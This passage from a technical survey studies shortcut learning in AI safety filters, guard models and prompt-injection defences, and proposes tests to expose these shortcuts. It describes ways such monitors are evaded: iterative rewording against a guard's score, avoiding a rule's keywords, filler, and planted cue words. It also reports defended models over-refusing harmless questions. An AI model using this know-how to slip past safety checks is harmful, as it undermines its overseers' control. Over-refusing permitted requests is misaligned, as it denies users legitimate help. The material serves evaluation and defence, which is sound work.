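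| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The paper says that a single such word raises refusals by 40% to 50% in both kinds of defence, but its figures don't support this. The prompts contained three of the words, and only ProtectAI v2 and LakeraGuard flagged these prompts at a rate at least 40 percentage points higher than ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts were also different texts, so the last column is a fairer comparison. Removing the words cut ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate by 30 percentage points, LakeraGuard's by 11 and Deepset's by one, so most of LakeraGuard's and Deepset's errors must have other causes. When Li and colleagues asked the defended language models to judge the same prompts, the models flagged at most 16%.

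ProtectAI v2 is a version of DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder that many entailment filters also use. It still relied on surface cues, even though it was trained directly on examples of attacks instead of on NLI data.

For the position test, Li and colleagues put two harmless questions in one prompt and counted a question as refused when they couldn't find an answer to it in the output. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. However, the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate data field, and StruQ trains models to give less authority to instructions in such fields, so ignoring that question was arguably the intended behaviour. The results for Mistral are better evidence, because both questions were part of the instruction. The two defended versions refused 62% and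 90% of the second questions, compared with 2% for the undefended model.

The evidence for a topic shortcut is the weakest. Defended models had lower average accuracy than undefended ones on three sets of academic questions. Mistral, for example, averaged 12.1% with StruQ and 23.3% without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to topics missing from the defence's training data, but they didn't test familiar topics for comparison. Five of the six averages also match those from the two-question prompts, so this may not be a separate experiment.

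### The same chain of causes, up to a point

| Stage | NLI | Guards that check responses | Prompt injection defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Crowd workers write a sentence for each label | Safety-trained models write the harmless responses, other models the harmful ones | Developers collect or write typical attacks |
| Imbalance | Negation appears mostly in contradictions | Refusals are nearly always labelled unharmful | Some words, and late positions, are typical of attacks |
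| Learned rule | A negation signals contradiction | A refusal signals a harmless response | Those words or positions signal an attack |
| Failure | A true hypothesis containing a negation | A harmful response containing a refusal | A harmless request with those words, or late in the prompt |

The problem therefore extends beyond NLI. In each case, the way people collected the examples made a superficial feature correlate with a label, and the model fails where that correlation does not hold.

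Refusal cues differ from the annotation artifacts in entailment datasets in two ways. A refusal is good evidence that a response is safe in ordinary use, since a chatbot that declines a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. It is more like "amazing" in a film review than "nobody" in a photo caption, and a guard that disregarded refusals might do worse on everyday traffic. A guard's cues are also in the text it checks, which an attacker may write or influence, whereas the cues in an entailment filter are in the hypothesis. This could make a guard's shortcut easier to exploit than the better-known shortcuts in NLI models.

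### Whether guards use the policy they are given

Some newer guards read a written policy along with the text, so they have two inputs, as NLI models do, and can fail by ignoring one of them. A guard that judges the text alone is the closest counterpart to an NLI model that ignores the premise. (In an entailment filter the roles would be reversed, because the rule is the hypothesis.)

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been defensible, if another rule covered the same behaviour. But DynaGuard's accuracy also fell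 from 81.65% to 74.23% when the researchers changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

DynaGuard's answers seem to depend on whether there is a policy, but often not on the particular rule. When the researchers deleted every rule, all three models labelled almost everything safe. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training eroded its ability to reason about policies. To show that, they would have needed to test the model DynaGuard was built from, and Qwen3-4B is a different, smaller model.

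Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it was built from. They labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard's F1 score was 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's full policy, while Scout scored 0.44 with the same policy. Only 2.7% of those posts were harmful, so these scores depend on about 27 posts, but Llama Guard also scored lower on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, with 0.73 to Scout's 0.92. Llama Guard did respond to the policy, which cut its false alarms on posts from verified organisations from 15% to 4%. It was made to check conversations with chatbots, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar kind of text.

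A guard model can misapply a policy even when it is given the text. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy averaging between 16 and 33 rules, and asked them to list the rules the conversation broke. The policies had three levels of difficulty, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's list was exactly right.

| Model | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules built on invented concepts |
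|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a guard from OpenAI that accepts custom policies, did far better on rules with exceptions when the researchers arranged the relevant parts of the policy for it and asked about one rule at a time. This means that much of its difficulty comes from combining rules. The policies with invented concepts prevent a model from relying on what it has already learned to treat as unsafe. Low scores on them could be a sign that the model usually relies on this, but these policies are also longer and harder to follow.

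Zhang and colleagues also found that models often matched keywords in the conversation to a rule regardless of who was speaking or whether the chatbot endorsed the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated claims the chatbot had only quoted or rejected as the chatbot's own. This resembles bart-large-mnli's errors on denouncements of hate speech. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but it is far larger than any entailment filter and was given the rules.

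One way to make a guard read its policy is to train it on the same text labelled under conflicting policies. For *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote policies for seven kinds of harm, ranging from permissive to strict, and labelled the same texts under each version. A model can't learn a fixed label for a text whose label depends on the policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose training data also includes labels that change with the policy, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image guards on cases where a new policy reverses the correct verdict on the same image. Srikanth and Rudinger applied the same principle when they rewrote premises for SNLI.

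The resulting guard, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. On test policies and texts that it hadn't seen in training, its F1 score for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, the company that released CoPE, and the labels for this test came from their own procedure. On ETHOS, which other researchers labelled, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% and Llama Guard 3 scored 83%. CoPE's large advantage over Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories, almost disappeared on this outside data. However, ETHOS uses a single definition of hate speech, which gives a guard little opportunity to benefit from reading the policy.

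## Tests that would reveal the shortcuts

An operator can look for shortcuts in an entailment filter without knowing anything about its training data. The tests in the table require the model's raw scores, and most also need a few hundred labelled messages. Each test changes only one thing, so if the score changes, there are few possible explanations.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What to measure | Sign of a shortcut |
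|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | The text | The rule | Average margin | Equivalent rules have very different averages |
| Shuffled words | The order of the text's words | The words and the rule | Share of decisions that stay the same | Decisions survive even where word order settles the answer |
| Keyword baseline | The classifier | The texts and labels | Errors of both classifiers | The filter repeats the baseline's errors |
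| Paraphrased rule | The rule's wording | Its meaning and the texts | Ranking of the texts | The ranking changes |
| Negated rule | An added "not" | The texts | Margins under both rules | Both margins are high, or the negated rule scores low on everything |
| Irrelevant rules | The rule's subject | The texts | Average margin for each text | Some texts score high whatever the rule |
| Paired texts | The few words that decide whether a text breaks the rule | Most other words and the rule | Share of pairs with both answers right | Both texts get the same answer |
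| Adaptive rewording | The wording of harmful texts | Their meaning and the rule | Share that pass within a set number of tries | The versions that pass have a surface feature in common |

### Measuring the rule's own pull

Scoring the rule against neutral texts gives an estimate of $f(h)$, the part of the margin that depends only on the rule. Ordinary messages on unrelated subjects are a better choice than an empty text, which is the quickest to test but resembles no premise in MultiNLI, so its score may mean little.

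Suppose that, over 200 messages that contain no threat, "This text contains a threat" has an average margin of −2.8 and "The writer is making a threat" has an average of −0.3. If the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a probability threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of 0, flags about 0.3% of the messages under the first wording and 38% under the second. The difference comes from the wording, because both statements are false of every message. Setting a separate threshold for each wording removes most of the difference. The operator should also check harmless messages on related subjects, because the wording may affect those scores less.

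### Shuffling the words

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MultiNLI pair, moving every word in both sentences from its original position. A model that ignores word order would give every shuffled version the same answer it gave the original pair, whether or not that answer was correct. The figures are percentages, and the last column excludes pairs that the model got wrong in every order.

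| Model | Correct in normal order | Shuffled versions correct, original correct | Shuffled versions correct, original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores word order | – | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses when words are shuffled | – | 33 | 33 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
| BART-large | 90.2 | 68.9 | 39.3 |

On pairs they originally got right, both real models fall between the two extremes. On the rest, they score slightly above guessing, perhaps only because the column leaves out pairs they got wrong in every shuffled version. The paper's headline figure is less useful. RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one of the 100 shuffled versions for 98.7% of pairs, but random guessing would do this for practically every pair.

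Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people do much worse than RoBERTa, but they gave the experts only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly.

They also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences. The headline figure fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the model may have learned to recognise shuffled text without changing how it processes normal sentences, so a filter can pass this test and still rely on shortcuts.

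For a filter, only the message should be shuffled. The result matters most for texts such as "not a threat, just a joke", where word order determines the answer. The test also needs a comparison with a model that had no NLI training. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, shuffling film reviews lowered accuracy by 13.5 points for untuned BERT and 6.4 points for the MultiNLI model. Untuned BERT started from a higher score, so the raw drops overstate how much the models differ in sensitivity to word order. As a share of each model's advantage over guessing, the losses were fairly close, at 45% and 37%.

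### A keyword baseline

If a simple classifier that sees only single words does well on a test set, a filter's good score on that set is weak evidence that the filter understands sentences. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) included such a baseline among 15 defences against malicious prompts. The baseline was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One of the paper's measures was AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

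| Defence | AUC, familiar datasets | Attacks caught | AUC, new datasets | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 0.99 | 61.8% | 0.95 | 39.6% |
| DeBERTa trained on the same data | 0.996 | 96.3% | 0.98 | 91.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.57 | 21.7% | 0.77 | 55.1% |

The random forest caught few attacks at its default threshold, but its AUC shows that vocabulary alone almost separates the two classes, even on new datasets. ProtectAI v2 had a lower AUC, but it is designed to detect prompt injection and jailbreaks, and many of the malicious prompts were plain harmful requests.

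Testing an entailment filter requires a second baseline, which flags any message that shares a key word with the rule. The messages this baseline gets wrong are the most informative. If the filter makes far more errors on them than on other messages of the same class, it probably relies on word overlap too.

Another approach is to remove the telltale words and test again. *The Illusion of Intent* applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score 0.5, so these probes were usually ranking harmless prompts above malicious ones. The removal must have left or created some other cue that misled them.

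### Changing the rule

When an operator paraphrases the rule, the number of flagged texts can change only because $f(h)$ has changed. The ranking of the texts is a better measure because $f(h)$ doesn't affect it.

Negating the rule can distinguish two faults. The table gives invented margins for a threat ("I will let your tyres down") and an unrelated text ("The museum closes at five"), each tested against "This text contains a threat" and "This text does not contain a threat".

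| Filter | Threat, rule | Threat, negated rule | Museum, rule | Museum, negated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Matches the subject and ignores "not" | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Treats "not" as a sign of contradiction | 2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The fault in the last row is harmless if the operator's rules contain no negation. The fault in the middle row is more serious, because a filter that ignores "not" in the rule may ignore it in messages too.

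To help estimate $g(p)$, the text's own effect on the margin, the operator averages each message's margin over about 20 irrelevant rules, such as "This text is about gardening". If messages with "never" or "zero" have unusually low averages, the next step is to add or remove that word in otherwise identical messages.

### Pairs of texts with different answers

The tests so far can show that a filter is sensitive to something it should ignore. A filter also has to notice the few words that matter, which contrast sets can test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed them in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Each set contains a test example and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct label. The edits keep the example's artifacts where possible, so a model that relies on them will repeat its answer to the original.

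Experts on each dataset wrote the edits without looking at a model's answers. Otherwise the set would mainly reflect one model's weaknesses, which was Bowman and Dahl's objection to adversarial test sets. Contrast sets are almost the reverse of adversarial examples, which change a model's answer without changing the correct label.

The main measure is consistency. A model scores on a set only if it gets every example in it right:

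$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{sets with every answer right}}{\text{all sets}}$$

Suppose we test a filter on 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless text. It labels both texts correctly in 40 pairs and gives both the same label in the other 60. Its accuracy is 70%, but its consistency, the share of pairs in which it labels both texts correctly, is 40%.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. The table shows four, with percentages of correct answers.

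| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence fits two pictures | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Consistency can't be compared between datasets, because some sets contain more examples than others. The edited examples weren't much harder for people. Team members who hadn't written them scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones.

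For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. An operator could write a useful set of 200 examples in a few days. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can only reveal failures, because nobody can write every relevant variation of a text.

Two pairs for the rule "The writer is making a threat" might look like this.

| Threat made | Threat reported |
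|---|---|
| I will let your tyres down if you park here again. | He says he will let your tyres down if you park here again. |
| Your brother said no. I will smash your guitar. | "No, I will smash your guitar," your brother said. |

The second pair uses exactly the same words in both texts, but a model could still tell them apart by the quotation marks, so the set also needs threats that contain quotations and reports that don't. The rule needs careful wording too, because "This text contains a threat" is arguably true of all four texts. Quoted hate speech posed the same problem in HateCheck. Several people should label each text, since passing on somebody's threat can itself be a threat.

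Pairs are also useful for training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained partly on 155,769 harmless texts, each matched to a harmful text with the same topic and sensitive vocabulary. According to the paper, this leaves intent as the only cue the model can use. That is optimistic, because the process that produced the harmless texts may have left its own patterns, as language models did when they wrote NLI hypotheses. A filter trained on such pairs therefore needs a test set written by someone else.

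### Rewording harmful texts

The first test uses ordinary paraphrases, which provide a baseline for judging an attacker's success. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model paraphrase chatbot responses and then discard any paraphrases whose meaning had changed. They ran six guard models on the remaining paraphrases and counted the responses for which at least one paraphrase changed a guard model's verdict.

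Guards flipped their verdict less than 1% of the time when they had confidently rated the original safe, but between 36% and 75% of the time, depending on the guard, when they had confidently rated it unsafe. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some of the unsafe groups were very small. The groups are also based on each guard's own verdicts, so some flips may have corrected an error.

Pinneri and Louizos open with an example in which the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scores 0.98 for safety, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scores 0.41. They treat the two as equivalent, but the second implies that the conversation is unsafe. It also contains the word "unsafe", so the low score could come from the keyword, the implication or both.

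A low flip rate isn't enough, because a filter that passes everything never flips. Pinneri and Louizos saw this problem when they trained guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target made flips rare, but the guards became more likely to call any response safe and lost about one point of accuracy. A more cautious target also reduced flips, and it raised accuracy by two to three points.

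An adaptive test of an entailment filter could work as follows.

1. Collect harmful texts that the filter flags.
2. Let a person or a language model reword each one up to 20 times, with the filter's score visible after each attempt.
3. Ask people who can't see the scores whether each version that passes is still harmful and still means the same.
4. Give the same texts 20 ordinary paraphrases each, and compare the success rates.
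5. Look for what the successful versions have in common, then reverse that one feature and test again.

Step 4 matters because repeated attempts succeed by luck. If each ordinary paraphrase has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, 64% of texts will pass at least once in 20 tries. Step 5 connects the result to a shortcut: if every version that passes has lost the word "threat", and putting it back restores the flag, the filter was relying on that word. Experiments that insert text need a similar control, such as the neutral sentences that Feng and colleagues used or the random words that Tasawong and colleagues appended to prompts.

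### Crossing harm with word overlap

Word overlap and harm usually occur together, since people who make threats tend to use threatening words. To separate the two, a test needs both harmful and harmless texts, with and without overlap. Suppose a filter flags the following shares of the texts in each of these four groups.

| | Shares a key word with the rule | Shares none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 62% |
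| Harmless | 71% | 4% |

If 90% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones share a key word with the rule, the totals are

$$0.9\times96+0.1\times62=92.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times71+0.9\times4=10.7$$

Overall, the filter detects 92.6% of harmful texts and raises false alarms on 10.7% of harmless ones. But it misses 38% of the harmful texts that don't share a key word and flags 71% of the harmless texts that do.

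The filter also flags harmless texts with a shared word more often than harmful texts without one. Averaged over the two columns, harm raises the chance of a flag by 41.5 percentage points. Averaged over the two rows, a shared word raises it by 50.5 points, so a shared word affects this filter's decisions more than harm does.

The overall detection and false alarm rates depend on the mix of texts, which an attacker can change. If harmful users learn to avoid the rule's words, so that only 10% of their texts contain one, detection falls to 65.4% even though the filter is unchanged. On a support forum where 60% of the harmless messages mention threats, false alarms rise to 44.2%.

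Sorting existing messages into the four groups is a reasonable start, but the groups may differ in other ways. For example, harmful texts without a shared word may also be vaguer. Writing four versions of each text avoids most of this problem.

| | With "threat" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat made | This is a threat: I will let your tyres down. | I will let your tyres down. |
| Threat reported | This was his threat: he will let your tyres down. | He says he will let your tyres down. |

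### Reporting the worst group

Operators who compare filters by their totals can pick the wrong one. Filter A in the table is the one from the example, and filter B is also invented. The figures are percentages.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, shared word: flagged | 96 | 89 |
| Harmful, no shared word: flagged | 62 | 82 |
| Harmless, shared word: flagged | 71 | 20 |
| Harmless, no shared word: flagged | 4 | 11 |
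| All harmful texts: flagged | 92.6 | 88.3 |
| All harmless texts: flagged | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Highest miss rate in any group | 38 | 18 |
| Highest false alarm rate in any group | 71 | 20 |

Filter A has better totals, but B's worst-group results are much better. If harmful users began avoiding the rule's words, B would still detect 82.7% of their texts. Worst-group reporting includes the last two rows alongside the totals, and it separates misses from false alarms because they cause different harms.

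Each group must be large enough to give a reliable miss rate. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful texts in every one of 20 groups, and the test has 25 harmful texts per group. There is an 87% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 20% or more by luck. It's better to choose a few groups in advance, with at least 100 harmful texts in each, than to divide the results afterwards and report the worst group.

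### What recent evaluations include

Developers of guard models often use XSTest to check for reliance on keywords, because its harmless prompts contain alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?" The paper reports an F1 score of 92.91 on XSTest and concludes that its guard doesn't rely on superficial word cues. The score alone doesn't support that conclusion, because XSTest mainly covers one of the four groups, harmless texts with suspicious words. A guard could do well on it and still miss harm in mild language. F1 also combines misses and false alarms into one number. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is more informative because it reports a false alarm rate of 4.00% alongside an F1 score of 95.26.

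*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds two tests. One moves the harmful part of a prompt to different positions among harmless filler, and several guards did much worse when it came early in a long text. The other checks whether the user's prompt changes a guard's verdict on the chatbot's response, which should depend on the response. The prompt changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and 6% for the paper's own guard. Entailment filters need the filler test too, since adding filler is an easy way to attack them.

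Broader comparisons give less detail. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose judging defences by how many attacks succeed, how many get past the filter, how many harmless queries it blocks, and how much delay and memory it adds. Their framework doesn't separate texts by wording. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested.

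Their main measure is weighted F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. This can hide the dominant failures, although they say it doesn't. If filter A checked 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless texts, its F1 score would be 0.64 for the harmful class and 0.94 for the harmless one. The weighted score would be 0.91, which does not reveal the 71% false alarm rate.

No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary harm and word overlap independently when testing an entailment filter, or to repeat such tests over several training runs.

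### An experiment on inheritance

To show that a filter's shortcut came from NLI data, researchers would need to run the tests on models that differ only in their NLI training.

1. Choose one encoder and prepare four versions of it: one with no NLI data, one trained on ordinary MultiNLI, one trained on MultiNLI with a debiasing method, and one trained on ANLI.
2. Use the same number of pairs for the last three. ANLI has 162,865 training pairs, so MultiNLI needs cutting to that size.
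3. Train each version many times with different random starting points.
4. Build the same filter from every model, with the same rule. Set each threshold on separate messages so that every filter flags 5% of harmless ones.
5. Run the tests, and compare the overlap gap, which is how much more often a filter flags texts that share a key word with the rule. In the invented example, the gap was 67 points for harmless texts and 34 for harmful ones.

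The version without NLI data is the hardest to design. BERT can use next-sentence prediction, but newer encoders can't, and an untuned model has only one run. Training this version on another task that uses pairs of texts, such as matching questions to answers, would solve both problems, though that task could introduce its own artifacts.

The number of runs also determines how small a difference the test can detect. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on Yahoo topics varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. If the overlap gap varies as much, a comparison of two versions with five runs each can only detect differences of about 13 points or more. With 20 runs each, it can detect differences of about 7 points. Most research groups have enough compute for 80 runs of a small encoder.

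| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Large gap with ordinary MultiNLI, small with no NLI data and with debiasing | The filter inherited the shortcut from MultiNLI |
| Similar gap in all four versions | The cause is the encoder's earlier training or the way the filter works |
| Small gap with no NLI data, large in the other three | NLI training causes the gap, but perhaps not through the artifact that the debiasing targeted |
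| Small gap only with ANLI | Something about ANLI helps, possibly its longer premises |
| Largest gap with no NLI data | NLI training reduces reliance on overlap |
| More variation within versions than between them | Chance matters more than the dataset, so operators should test individual models |

A large gap between MultiNLI and ANLI results wouldn't rule out MultiNLI's artifacts as a cause, since ANLI has artifacts too. *Out of Order* (2020) reports that RoBERTa models trained for ANLI were still sometimes insensitive to word order.

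A model trained on a different dataset can also do poorly for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on CommitmentBank, a small dataset built without the usual crowd-writing process, and its accuracy on Yahoo topics was only 19.9%. When they trained it on MultiNLI first, accuracy was 17.8%. They suggest that the models had lost some of their ability to distinguish topics. A filter that detects nothing would also show no gap, so the experiment should report overall detection alongside the gap.

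Testing two debiased versions of the entailment model would be better than testing one. Removing cues in the hypothesis should mainly change how much the rule's wording affects the filter's score regardless of the text being checked. Removing the overlap shortcut should shrink the difference in how the filter treats texts that share many words with the rule and texts that share few. If each method changed only its own target, that would be much stronger evidence that the filter inherited the shortcuts from the entailment model than a general improvement would be.

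Planting a cue would be an even more direct test. Researchers could add a rare, harmless word, such as "teal", to 5,000 contradictory hypotheses in MultiNLI, train the encoder, and then add the word to messages that the filter checks. If "teal" lowered scores more than an unplanted word like "beige", the filter would have inherited a shortcut known to come from the altered hypotheses. The test would also show whether a cue learned from hypotheses still works in the premise, where an attacker can put it.
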